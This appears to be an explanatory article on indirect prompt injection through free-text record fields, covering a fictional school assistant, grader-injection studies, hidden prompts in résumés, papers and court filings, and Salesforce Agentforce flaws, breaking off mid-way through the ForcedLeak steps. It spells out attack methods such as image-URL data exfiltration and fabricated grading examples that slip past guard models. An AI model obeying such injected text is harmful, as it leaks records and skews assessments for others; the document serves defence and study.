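# Indirect prompt injection through text that users write into institutional records

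## How text in a record can become an instruction to an AI assistant

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software that contains a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The attacker writes text where the model will later read it, such as in a web page, an email or a form, without interacting with the model directly. The model then acts on that text as if the person using the software had asked for it. Forms deserve separate attention because institutions collect so much text through them, and many institutions now connect language models to the databases that store it.

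A record system is the database where an institution keeps its files on people or cases, such as a student information system, a customer database or a help desk. Much of a record consists of fixed entries, such as a date of birth or an attendance code from a short list, but most record systems also have free-text fields, where a person can write anything. Parents use these fields to explain absences, job applicants to describe earlier jobs, customers to explain what broke, and students to reply in class discussions. Staff write in record systems too, often about sensitive matters. Schools in the Canadian province of Nova Scotia complete pupils' re-entry plans directly in their system, which now also has categories for school psychologists' records, according to the Nova Scotia Department of Education's *September 2026 Updates to PowerSchool and TIENET* (2026).

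When only people read these fields, an odd remark in one of them had little effect, because a clerk would notice it and move on. It can have more effect when the first reader is an AI assistant, a language model that is connected to the record system, answers staff questions and may also call tools. A tool is a function, such as a database search or an email program, that the surrounding software runs whenever the model outputs a request for it in a set format.

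### One request, step by step

A fictional secondary school has 900 pupils. Parents report absences through a web form with fields for the date, the child's name and the reason, and the software saves each note in that child's record. A parent's account has narrow privileges (the things an account or program may read, change or send) and can open only one child's record. The school office has an AI assistant that works under the administrator's account, so it can read all 900 records and send email from the school's address.

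On Monday morning the administrator asks who was away last week and why. Roughly the following happens.

1. The software puts together a prompt, the text on which the model will run. It contains the vendor's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the administrator's question.
2. The model outputs a request for a tool, in this case a search of last week's absences. The software runs the search with the administrator's privileges.
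3. The database returns names, dates, attendance codes and the parents' notes. The software adds all of it to the prompt, under a label that marks it as the output of a tool.
4. The model runs again, now over the whole text from the vendor's first line to the last parent's note. It produces either an answer for the administrator or a further tool request, and in the second case the process returns to step 2.

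An assistant that goes round this loop several times without a person in between, choosing each step itself, is an agent.

Nearly all the notes will be about colds and dentist appointments, but suppose one parent uses the box to write to the assistant instead. If the model treats that note as part of its task, its next output will be a tool request that the administrator never wanted. The software can't distinguish this request from one prompted by the administrator's question, because both have the same format. It runs both with access to 900 records and a working mailbox.

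### Why the model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

All the text in step 4 reaches the model as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Model developers label each part of the sequence with its role, such as system, user or tool. They train the model to rank system instructions above a user's and to treat tool output as information, not instructions. But the labels are also tokens in the same sequence. The model has learned from examples to give them weight, and no separate mechanism enforces the ranking. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes what happens inside a model as "only ever 'next token'", with no underlying distinction between data and instructions. Microsoft gives developers the same explanation in the documentation for its agent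 software.

Researchers can measure how strongly the labels affect a model. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different role labels in turn. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because each passage appeared under all five labels, the probe could learn only from the differences that the labels themselves made to that activity.

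They first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening, in which the model gpt-oss-20b had produced some reasoning before its answers. With the correct labels in place, the probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. That figure should have fallen sharply when they removed every label, but it was still 83%. When they put the entire conversation inside a user label, the probe gave the same passages an 85% probability of being reasoning and 2% of being user text, so the wording was producing the signal that the labels were supposed to produce.

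In a second test, which is closer to the absence note, Ye and colleagues put text that reads like a user's request inside a tool label, where a model should treat it as outside material. In three of the models, the probes still classed it as user text with a probability between 79% and 88%. The measure also partly predicted whether attacks would succeed. Over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

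Models do not obey every injected instruction. In another of their experiments, with 100 trials, an ordinary injected command succeeded 0 to 2% of the time against most models and 26% of the time against gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues argue that models resist such commands mainly because they saw similar attacks in training, and much less because they recognize where the text came from. If so, a low success rate for familiar attacks is limited evidence that models will resist unfamiliar ones. The probe results fit this explanation, though a probe shows how a model represents a text and only partly what the model does with it.

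### The definition and where it came from

The term "prompt injection" dates from September 2022, slightly before the indirect form of the attack. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) recalls coining it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one prompt, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In most early examples, the attacker was the user, typing into a chatbot to make it ignore its instructions.

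Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of indirect prompt injection. In this attack, someone other than the user places instructions in data that a model is likely to retrieve, and so affects other people's systems without any access to them. They argued that when an application feeds retrieved text to a model that can call tools, processing that text amounts to running arbitrary code.

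To show that the attack worked, the researchers built a test application on OpenAI's models, with tools much like those of the fictional school office. It could search, open web pages, read and send email, look through an address book and save notes to a memory. In one demonstration, an incoming email caused the model to forward the message to the contacts in the address book, where other models might read it. In another, the model saved part of the injected text in its memory. After a restart, that text influenced the model again as soon as the user asked it to look up the last conversation. The researchers also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, by putting text in a web page that the user had open. Some prompts that Bing Chat blocked when a user typed them took effect when they were in the page.

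Greshake and colleagues showed that these attacks are possible, but they reported single demonstrations, without success rates, and their test application handled only content they had prepared. Their attack on a code-completion tool was much weaker inside larger programs, and the models they tested are now several generations old. Their description of how the text reaches the model still applies. They distinguish passive delivery, where the text waits for a search to find it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it, as with an email. A record field involves some of both, since the author submits the text to the institution, and it then stays in the database until a staff member happens to ask a question that retrieves it.

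The usage of "prompt injection" has changed. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Prompt Injection?* applies the term to any malicious input that tricks a model, including input that gets it past its safety guidelines. That definition includes jailbreaking, where users try to extract forbidden output for themselves. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking because developers who equate them conclude that the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer, and ignore the problem.

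For record systems, the most useful definition of indirect prompt injection is based on authority. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as instructions in outside content that influence an agent beyond the authority granted to that content. For example, a parent has the authority to state in a note why a child was away, but not to direct what the assistant does next. Indirect prompt injection is therefore an attack in which a model follows text as an instruction when it was supposed to read that text as data, although the text's author has no authority over the model.

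### The gap between the author's privileges and the reader's

Computer security had a name for the underlying problem, the "confused deputy", decades before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use, and Tymshare had given it permission to write in the compiler's home directory so that it could save them. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing data.

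The customer could not have done this himself, but he had a program with higher privileges do it for him. A program in that position is called a confused deputy. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from both the customer and its own permission, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare first tried a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but this soon proved too simple for some applications. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. A customer without a capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

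In the fictional school, the parent corresponds to Hardy's customer, the assistant to the compiler, and the other 899 pupils' records to the billing file. Hardy's compiler correctly passed on the file name it received, and a designer could trace that name back to the customer and attach the right authority to it. A language model, however, produces a tool request from the whole prompt at once, and no part of the request is marked as coming from the parent. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, because one can reduce the risk and the damage but cannot repair the deputy itself.

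He does pass on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Once the first absence note enters the prompt, the assistant would have to lose access to the records of every child but one. Once a second note arrives from a different family, the assistant would be limited to the few privileges the two parents share, and could not answer the administrator's reasonable question about last week. An assistant that follows the rule and stays useful needs a more elaborate design than the four steps above.

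Willison offers a quicker check, which he calls the lethal trifecta. An assistant is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and some way to send data out. The school's assistant has all three, since it can read pupil records, read notes written by parents, and send email. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. Willison lists well over a dozen products in which researchers found the problem between April 2023 and mid-2025, and writes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, generally by closing the channel through which data could leave. Email is the most obvious channel, but data can also leave in the address of an image requested from an outside server or of a link that the user clicks.

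The trifecta covers only data theft. An assistant that cannot send data outside can still alter or delete records if it has the tools to do so, and an assistant with no tools can still give its user a false answer.

### SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting

Web developers who first encounter prompt injection tend to think of SQL injection, the attack it is named after. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a program pastes a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, a visitor who knows the syntax can end the data early and begin a new command. Programs can permanently prevent this by using parameterised queries throughout. The program sends the command with placeholders and the visitor's text separately, and the database engine treats that text as a value whatever it contains.

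Stored cross-site scripting is a closer parallel. The attacker puts a script into something that a website saves, such as a comment or a support ticket. The script runs only when a staff member opens the item in their browser, and it runs in a session with that person's privileges. As in the absence-note example, an outsider submits text that is stored in a record and later takes effect with the reader's access.

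In the spring of 2026, code hidden in a support ticket led to a very large data breach at Canvas, a platform on which thousands of schools and universities run their courses. No language model was involved. *The Instructure Canvas Breach 2026* (Helme, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from the account that Instructure, the company behind Canvas, gave its customers. On 22 April, somebody with a free teacher account submitted a support ticket that included a file with hidden code. On 25 April, a customer-service representative opened the ticket, and the code ran in the representative's session. Between 28 and 30 April, the attackers used that session to take data out through Canvas's own programming interfaces. The group behind the attack, ShinyHunters, claimed 8,809 institutions as victims.

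Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) confirms that the attackers exploited a flaw in the handling of support tickets, and lists usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages among the data involved. On 7 May the same group broke in again through a second flaw. Instructure's *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes both intrusions to a free teacher account. According to Helme, the second flaw was in the discussion feature, and the attackers used it to put a ransom note on the login pages of roughly 300 schools. Helme infers that a single representative's session could reach the data of every institution on the platform, because he sees no other good explanation for the scale of the theft, but Instructure has not described how far such sessions reach.

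Attackers have already targeted schools through this route from an outsider's text to a privileged reader. A browser can distinguish scripts from ordinary text, so a site can tell it to run only scripts that carry a fresh random code from the site. Helme argues that such a policy could well have stopped the first intrusion at the support desk. This defence does not carry over to language models, because the instructions and descriptions they read are both ordinary sentences. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one parameterised queries provide for SQL injection, and warns that treating it as one more injection flaw leads developers to trust defences that do not fully prevent it.

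This difference leads to others. Prompt injection is harder to filter because a request can be phrased in English in endless ways, whereas an attack on a database or a browser has to follow the syntax of SQL or a scripting language. The attacker also needs less technical skill. But prompt injection is less reliable, which helps the defender. A script that works once will normally work each time someone opens the page, while a model may follow an injected instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. David C also thinks it likely that attackers will have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls could reveal its early stages to an institution that logs them. The variation between runs also makes testing less conclusive, since an assistant that passed yesterday may fail today on the same note.

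His larger worry is that the rush to put language models into every application could repeat the history of SQL injection. That attack was publicly known in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them.

### Assistants in school and university record systems

Schools and universities already have AI assistants on their record systems. How closely they resemble the fictional school depends on whether text from students or families enters each assistant's prompt, and on what the assistant can do afterwards.

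PowerSchool, whose student information system is widely used in American schools, sells an assistant called PowerBuddy for Data Analysis. According to PowerSchool's *Introducing Connected Intelligence PowerBuddy for Data Analysis*, a staff member types a question in plain language, and the assistant writes an SQL query, runs it and summarises or charts the result. Rama's *PowerSchool Releases AI-Powered Tools for Students, Admins* mentions absentee rates and staffing levels among the subjects of these questions. PowerSchool presents the Bartlett district in Tennessee, which has nearly 9,000 students, as a customer that wanted quicker answers about attendance and discipline.

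Its published descriptions therefore document access to attendance and discipline data, but they do not state whether a query can return the free text that often accompanies such data, such as a parent's explanation or a teacher's account of an incident. An absentee rate is a count of codes and contains nothing a parent wrote, but a query that also fetches the notes puts their text in the prompt. The descriptions also do not mention any ability to send messages or change records, so on the public evidence this assistant has the first part of the trifecta, may have the second, and is not known to have the third.

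PowerSchool has a separate assistant for families, which uses the student information system to answer questions such as how often a child has been absent. PowerSchool did not specify in its announcement how it limits the assistant's access. If the assistant can see only what the family may see, it has little access that a parent lacks, so a parent who injected text would gain little.

Plain-language querying has reached universities as well. In *Democratizing Data*, a poster session on 30 September 2026, Dyer and Morgan (2026) presented a tool that turns English questions into SQL across a student information system. Dyer is chief technology officer of Southeastern University, and Morgan works for the software company Jenzabar. Their summary mentions enrolment trends, financial summaries and retention, but not free-text fields. It stresses that reports respect each user's role. Such controls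 restrict what staff can see based on who is asking, but they do not limit what an applicant's or student's text might trigger once someone in a senior role has asked a question.

Canvas offers the clearest documented case of a model reading what students write. When an instructor presses the button to summarize a class discussion, the Discussion Summary feature sends the model the discussion prompt and all the replies, including any personal details in them, according to GMHEC's help page, *Canvas*. The model ignores images, audio and video. Only the instructor sees the summary unless he or she posts it, and the page mentions no tools that the model could call. A hostile reply could at most distort the summary. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this kind of harm in 2023 when they made Bing Chat misreport search results. A related feature flags how relevant and substantive individual replies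 are, according to Montclair State University's *What IgniteAI features are available now in Canvas?* This gives students much the same motive to write for the model as they have with AI graders.

Ohio University's *IgniteAI features in Canvas* does not make clear whether Canvas's AI search reads student replies. It lists the material covered as course pages, announcements, discussion prompts and assignment descriptions, nearly all written by teachers, and excludes uploaded files. But it also suggests using the search to find students' posts.

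Canvas's IgniteAI Agent is the product that most resembles the fictional assistant. Instructure released it to administrators in January 2026 and later to instructors. Administrators at hundreds of institutions had used it by the second release, according to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent Now Available for Instructors in the U.S. and Latin America*. Its functions include finding students, viewing their progress and performance, managing discussions and conversation threads, and drafting and sending messages to students, according to Instructure's *Announcing IgniteAI Agent Availability for Admins*. The agent works through more than 500 of Canvas's programming interfaces and can do anything its user can do in Canvas, according to Instructure's *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent*, but Instructure's *What IgniteAI Agent Can't Do* lists changing grades in the gradebook as an exception.

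Private data and a way to send messages are therefore on the list. It is less clear whether the agent reads untrusted text. An agent that manages discussion threads presumably takes in some of what students have posted, but Instructure does not specify which text enters the prompt. It does say that the agent cannot process uploaded files or fetch anything from outside Canvas, which removes two common sources of injected text. The agent's messaging is also more limited than the school's mailbox, since the documented messages go to students and the announcement mentions no outside addresses. Instructure adds that the agent acts only when its user prompts it and asks for approval at key points. The protection this gives depends on which actions count as key points and how carefully a busy administrator reads the screen.

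Not all institutions have switched on the agent. Boise State University's *Canvas AI Features (Ignite AI)* (2026) records that in June 2026 the university had both versions disabled in its live system, with the administrators' version enabled only in the test environment.

A web search in December 2026 found no public report of an attack on a school's administrative AI assistant through a record field, so the absence note remains a hypothetical example. The lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, because these products are new, an institution that noticed an attack might well keep quiet about it, and a message the assistant sent under an administrator's name could look as if the administrator had sent it. The published demonstrations and product flaws come from business software with the same structure, in which an outsider fills in a form, such as the web form for sales enquiries in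 Salesforce's customer database, and an employee's assistant later reads the entry with the employee's access.

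## Students, applicants and authors who write to the AI that judges them

In the simplest form of indirect prompt injection, a writer tries to get a better assessment of their own work. A language model may now read a student's exam answer, a job applicant's résumé or a researcher's paper before a person does, or instead of one. The writer needs no access to other people's records, and the model needs no tools, because the writer only hopes to change the model's ordinary output, such as a mark or a ranking.

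*ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on hiring software, calls the attack unusually clean in hiring because the applicant controls an entire document. A recruiter may also open that document, so an applicant who writes to the model has a reason to hide the text from the recruiter.

### Two tests of AI graders

*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) tested injection on 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. The researchers collected 100 real student answers to each question and had five models mark them with and without added text. The models were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each received the question, the student's answer, a reference answer and the marking rubric. The researchers had each model mark every answer five times to average out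 chance variation.

The researchers put the attacker in the position of an ordinary exam candidate. The student submits once, sees nothing but the final score, and knows neither the model nor the rubric, so the same added text has to work on every question. They tried three kinds of text:

- hand-written commands to award full marks;
- machine-refined commands, which a second model revised over several rounds according to the scores it obtained on practice questions;
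- fabricated examples, which contained no command, only a long series of invented marking decisions that gave every answer full marks.

The attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim) averaged 56.9% across all graders and subjects, but it varied greatly between graders. Hand-written commands raised the score of every answer that Llama-3.1-8B marked, by between 40% and 83% of the scale depending on the subject. With Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model, they raised the scores of between 84% and 91% of answers. Fewer than 10% of the commands worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether people or a model had written them. In some subjects, its average marks for the altered answers fell slightly, so a student who tried this could lose marks. Claude was much more susceptible to fabricated examples, which were also the most effective kind of attack overall. Machine-refined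 commands did worse than hand-written ones, apparently because the model refining them received only a score, which didn't show why an attempt had failed.

Li and colleagues count any rise in the score as a success, so the 56.9% success rate doesn't measure how much a student would gain. When GPT-5-mini had a warning in its prompt, fabricated examples raised 73% of its scores, but by only 12% of the scale on average. On a question worth three points, that is about a third of a point. The five grading models are also smaller or older than today's leading models, but a school with thousands of answers to mark has good reason to choose a cheap one.

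The researchers then tried two protections that don't require retraining the grader. The first was a warning in the grading prompt, different versions of which marked the student's answer as untrusted, listed common tricks, restated that only the official rubric counts, or did all three. The second was a guard model, a separate classifier that reads each answer before the grader does and rejects those that seem to contain an injection. The table shows the share of answers whose scores still rose under the warning and under PIGuard, the most effective guard model they tested.

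| Grader | Hand-written commands, warning | Hand-written commands, PIGuard | Fabricated examples, warning | Fabricated examples, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The warning changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, but it left most of the graders open to attack. Its position may matter, because in Qwen3-4B a warning placed before the student's answer drew the model's attention away from the injected command more effectively than one placed after it. PIGuard did better than the warnings and seldom flagged an honest answer, but it missed more than a fifth of the fabricated examples. Another guard model, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the hand-written commands but only 3% of the fabricated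 examples, which do not resemble the attacks that such classifiers are usually trained on. The figures for PIGuard also rest on the assumption that the school can give a rejected answer the mark it deserved, which in practice means extra work.

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) includes a smaller injection test in a study of Estonia's national exams. Estonia is moving these exams to computers, and its education agency gave the researchers pupils' essays from a 2024 trial session. The ninth-grade rubric has nine categories worth up to three points each, for a maximum of 27. The researchers sent each essay to a model nine times, once per category. Without injection, 64% of the total marks from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell within the two human raters' range.

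For the injection test, they chose 100 ninth-grade essays at random and added a sentence to the end of each, telling the grader to ignore the rubric and give top marks. GPT-4.1 marked these essays with the same prompt as before, which had no protection against injection. Every score rose by between 2 and 16 points out of 27, with an average rise of 6.43.

Karjus and colleagues seem to understate the gains when they describe them as small except for a few essays. GPT-4.1's marks normally differed from the average of the two human raters by 2.94 points, less than half the gain from the added sentence. The model gave ninth-graders about 17.8 points on average, so if the 100 essays were typical, the sentence raised the average to about 24. But the test used one model, one sentence and an unprotected prompt, and the researchers say it was not systematic.

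They argue that a process with people in it would probably catch such injections, but they did not test this. One of their proposals has a human rater mark every essay alongside the model. That rater seems likely to notice the injected sentence, which stood in plain view at the end of the essay. In their other proposal, the model marks first and people concentrate on borderline and disputed essays, so an essay with an inflated mark near the top of the scale might never reach a person. Comparing scores would not always help either. Estonia sends an upper-secondary essay to a third rater when the first two scores differ by more than 30%, and the average gain here was 24% of the scale. The protection therefore depends on someone reading the whole essay. The EU's AI Act gives some support to that arrangement, since it classes exam grading as a high-risk use and requires human oversight.

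### A quiz problem that was not on the page

The fabricated examples influenced graders without containing any instructions. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a related effect in two assistants that were not grading. He prepared two PDF versions of an algebra quiz. The printed pages looked the same, with five problems and an optional challenge, but one file also contained text that only software could read.

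This is possible because a PDF's text layer, which programs use for searching and copying, can differ from the visible page. *Too Easily Fooled?* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had used the same property with simple sums. GPT-4o marked a correct sum as false when the file contained an instruction in white text to do so, just as it did when the text was black. But when the researchers gave six models a screenshot of the page instead of the file, none could detect the white text.

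Howard gave each version of the quiz to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, in a fresh session, and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. The hidden text included requests to AI systems, such as one to identify their maker and version, and a sixth algebra problem in the same style as the visible five. Neither assistant visibly complied with the requests, but both solved the sixth problem. Claude noted that the problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had included it for completeness. Before solving the problem, Codex stated that it treated embedded notes to AI as content, not instructions.

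Howard explains the result by the difference between data and authority. The user had asked for answers to a quiz, and anyone looking at it would have counted five problems. Both assistants refused to follow commands in the file, but they let other text in the same file add to the work the user had requested.

What the two assistants did is defensible, because the user wanted a complete answer sheet, the file did contain six problems, and both assistants disclosed where the sixth had come from. Howard also ran each model only once on each version, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens. Even so, the result matters for record systems, because staff often rely on the records for the details of a task. Suppose the administrator at the fictional school asks the assistant to handle whatever parents have requested in their absence notes. The notes then define the job, and every parent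 has some say in what the assistant does under the administrator's account. A filter that looks for commands to an AI might not flag such a note.

### Résumés

Job applicants were hiding text from recruiters before language models began to read résumés. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company where one of them works. Their detector first looks for text that a person could not see, such as text that is tiny or almost the colour of the background. A language model then decides whether the hidden text is a deliberate attempt to influence screening. The detector found such attempts in 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

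Zhang and colleagues call all of these prompt injections, but more than 90% consisted of additional skills, invented experience or words from the job description, with no instruction. Applicants were already adding such text in 2019 to get past software that matched keywords. A hidden list of skills can mislead a model, but the model still processes it as data, so it falls outside the previous section's definition of indirect prompt injection. Instructions made up 9.5% of the cases in a collection from July 2024 to November 2025, and 4.3% in another that goes back to 2019. Across both collections, roughly 140 résumés contained instructions, or one in 1,400.

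In the longer collection, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall. Both explanations are plausible, but the résumés alone cannot confirm either. In the collection that covers only recent applicants, the number of résumés with hidden text kept growing because applications grew faster than the share declined.

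These figures could be too high or too low. Judging by the cases the researchers checked by hand, about 14% of the detector's finds are false alarms. They also examined 100 résumés that had passed the detector's checks and found no hidden text, but that sample is too small to rule out a fair number of misses. Two general-purpose injection detectors found only 5% and 7% of the known cases, because they look for commands and most of the hidden text reads like any other résumé. The study measured attempts, and nobody knows how many of these applicants got an interview because of the hidden text.

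### Papers sent for peer review

In peer review, researchers judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it, and some now have a chatbot do part of the work. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained hidden instructions to AI reviewers, according to the copy of its story in the AI Incident Database, *Positive review only* (2025). Smithsonian Magazine reports that there were 17 papers and credits the reporters Shogo Sugiyama and Ryosuke Eguchi with finding them.

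In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) repeated the search and found 18 papers with hidden prompts, all on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before peer review. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three contained a request to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained an outline of the whole review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Much of the wording was nearly identical across papers, so the authors probably copied it from one another.

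Lin considers 18 a lower bound. An author gains most from such text while the paper is under review, and can delete it before posting the paper publicly. The search could find only papers whose authors had left the text in, because outsiders can't access submission systems.

Some people defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap only has to expose the reviewer, for instance by making the chatbot review a different paper, whereas these instructions all favoured the author. Lin mentions teachers who do set traps that only expose AI use, by hiding an instruction in an assignment so that an odd word turns up in any essay a chatbot has written. The rules for reviewers also vary. Of the top 100 medical journals, 46% prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Starting with its 2026 conference,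 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence adds an official AI review, without a score, to the human ones.

Whether hidden instructions work seems to depend on what the reviewer asks the model for. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu and colleagues tested them on 26 rejected conference papers, using four commercial models. They found that carefully written prompts could reliably change the tone of a review, according to the summary in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (2025). Lin cites an experiment in *Are We There Yet?* (2024) in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own informal test, hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism or a negative review.

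### Court filings

In a legal case, the writer has an opponent who is entitled to see and answer everything that might influence the decision. In August 2026, the lawyer Brendan Palfreyman drew attention to a Connecticut case in an article for his firm, Harris Beach Murtha, titled *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026). A man who was suing a medical company without a lawyer had filed a motion on 24 July containing extra text in tiny white type. According to the court's order, reproduced in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), he used this text to tell any AI model that read the document to agree with him and to work towards reversing a clerk's decision against him.

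The hidden prompt could not have worked, because the court does not use AI to process documents. Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that someone at the court noticed more white space than usual on the page and looked closer. When the court ordered the man to explain himself, he hid more text in his reply, this time nonsense. He later described the original text as an audit of the court's AI systems. He argued that it could do no harm, since a court without AI would never notice it and a court with AI would learn something about its system.

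Judge Walter Spader Jr. did not accept this. He called the conduct "serious litigation abuse" and revoked the man's right to file documents electronically, according to SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026). His reasoning applies whether or not the text had any effect. The system relies on the judge and the other side both reading what the filer wrote, and the opponent cannot answer an argument made in a hidden message to the court's software. The judge did not object to the use of AI itself, which he thinks can help people who cannot afford a lawyer.

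Earlier in 2026, a Brazilian labour court's AI flagged hidden text in which lawyers asked for superficial scrutiny, and the court fined them about $16,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*. Other courts' AI may not catch such text. Techdirt notes that lawyers who have experimented with hidden text found that some models point it out and others do not.

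Hidden text can remain in a record after someone discovers it. Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, downloaded the Connecticut filings from the court system's website after the court had exposed the hidden passages, and found them still there. If the court later adopts an AI assistant and a clerk asks it about old cases, the assistant could read those passages.

### Injections on public web pages

School and company records are private, so researchers cannot easily count the injections in them, but they can count injections on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in a public archive from October 2025 and added results from two services that scan the internet for connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. Of those pages, 9,676 came from the archive, or about eight for every million addresses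 searched.

Site operators had put 78% of the injections on their own sites, in many cases to disrupt or keep away programs that copy web content. Another 20% were in material that platforms publish for others, such as job advertisements. Only 220, or 1.4%, came from comments and similar contributions by users, the closest equivalent on the web to a free-text field in an institutional record. The injections included 502 demands for a positive review and 48 attempts to promote a job candidate, much like the hidden text in papers and résumés. The search depended on known English phrases, so it missed unfamiliar wording. It also used an archive of public pages, which contains little from behind a login, where institutions keep their records.

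Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether such text has any effect. They took 100 of the injections and asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them, presenting each page in four formats. In 5,200 runs, the models followed the injected instruction 81 times (1.6%), including six in which the model had identified the instruction as malicious. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models read a page as plain text. The other formats preserve some of the page's structure, from which a model can infer that a passage was hidden from human readers.

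These rates are far below the 56.9% for AI graders, perhaps partly because the students' text concerned the grader's task, whereas much of the web text had nothing to do with writing a summary. Plain text is probably the most relevant format for record systems, because a comment or a reason for absence normally reaches the assistant without layout. However, the test covered only summaries, not assistants that can search records or send email.

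Only 13 of the 15,387 injections on the web asked a model to reveal secrets or its standing instructions. These mainly targeted customer-support assistants, which are often connected to user data and internal systems. The students, applicants and litigants were not trying to extract secrets either. Their cases show that ordinary people have a motive to write to the model that judges them and can do so without much technical skill.

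An injection that sways a grade changes one entry in the writer's own record, through an output that the model was going to produce anyway. It doesn't leak data, but it harms the other candidates and anyone who relies on the grade. The graders in these experiments received one answer at a time and returned a score, so they had only one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the untrusted text.

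## Salesforce Agentforce: three disclosures through one web form

Business software often has the two parts of the trifecta that the AI graders lacked. Many sales departments keep their records in Salesforce's customer database, and Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform on which companies build agents that work with that database. According to the security company PromptArmor, these agents read customer records, draft messages, take actions and display their answers inside the Salesforce web application.

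Between September 2025 and September 2026, three security companies each published a way for a stranger to turn an Agentforce agent against the company using it. The attacks were ForcedLeak (Noma Security), PipeLeak (Capsule Security) and SalesBleed (Zenity Labs). All three began with an entry in the same kind of web form.

The companies that found these flaws sell security products for AI agents. Noma had recently raised $100 million for its platform, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. The companies therefore had a commercial reason to give the flaws memorable names and stress the danger. But Salesforce changed its software after each disclosure, so it evidently accepted that something needed fixing.

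### A form that anyone can fill in

The form comes from Web-to-Lead, a standard Salesforce feature. A company puts the form on its public website or offers it to visitors at a conference. Whatever people type goes directly into the database as a lead, the record of a possible customer.

Somebody who submits a lead has even fewer privileges than the parent in the fictional school, who has an account. Anybody can submit one under any name without logging in, but they cannot open any record in the database, including the one they just created. Sales staff want to follow up enquiries, so an attacker can expect somebody to ask the agent about a new one eventually.

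### ForcedLeak: an expired domain on the list

Noma reported ForcedLeak to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it that September. It affected any organization that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on, according to The Hacker News (2025). Its CVSS score, which rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, rose from 9.1 to 9.4, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*.

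The injected text went into the form's Description field, where a visitor would normally explain what they want. The attack then ran as follows.

1. Salesforce saved the text with the rest of the lead.
2. An employee asked the agent about the lead, and the agent retrieved the record.
3. The model followed the text in the record as well as the employee's question, and looked up the email addresses of the company's leads.
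4. The model added an image to its answer and wrote the email addresses into the web address of that image.
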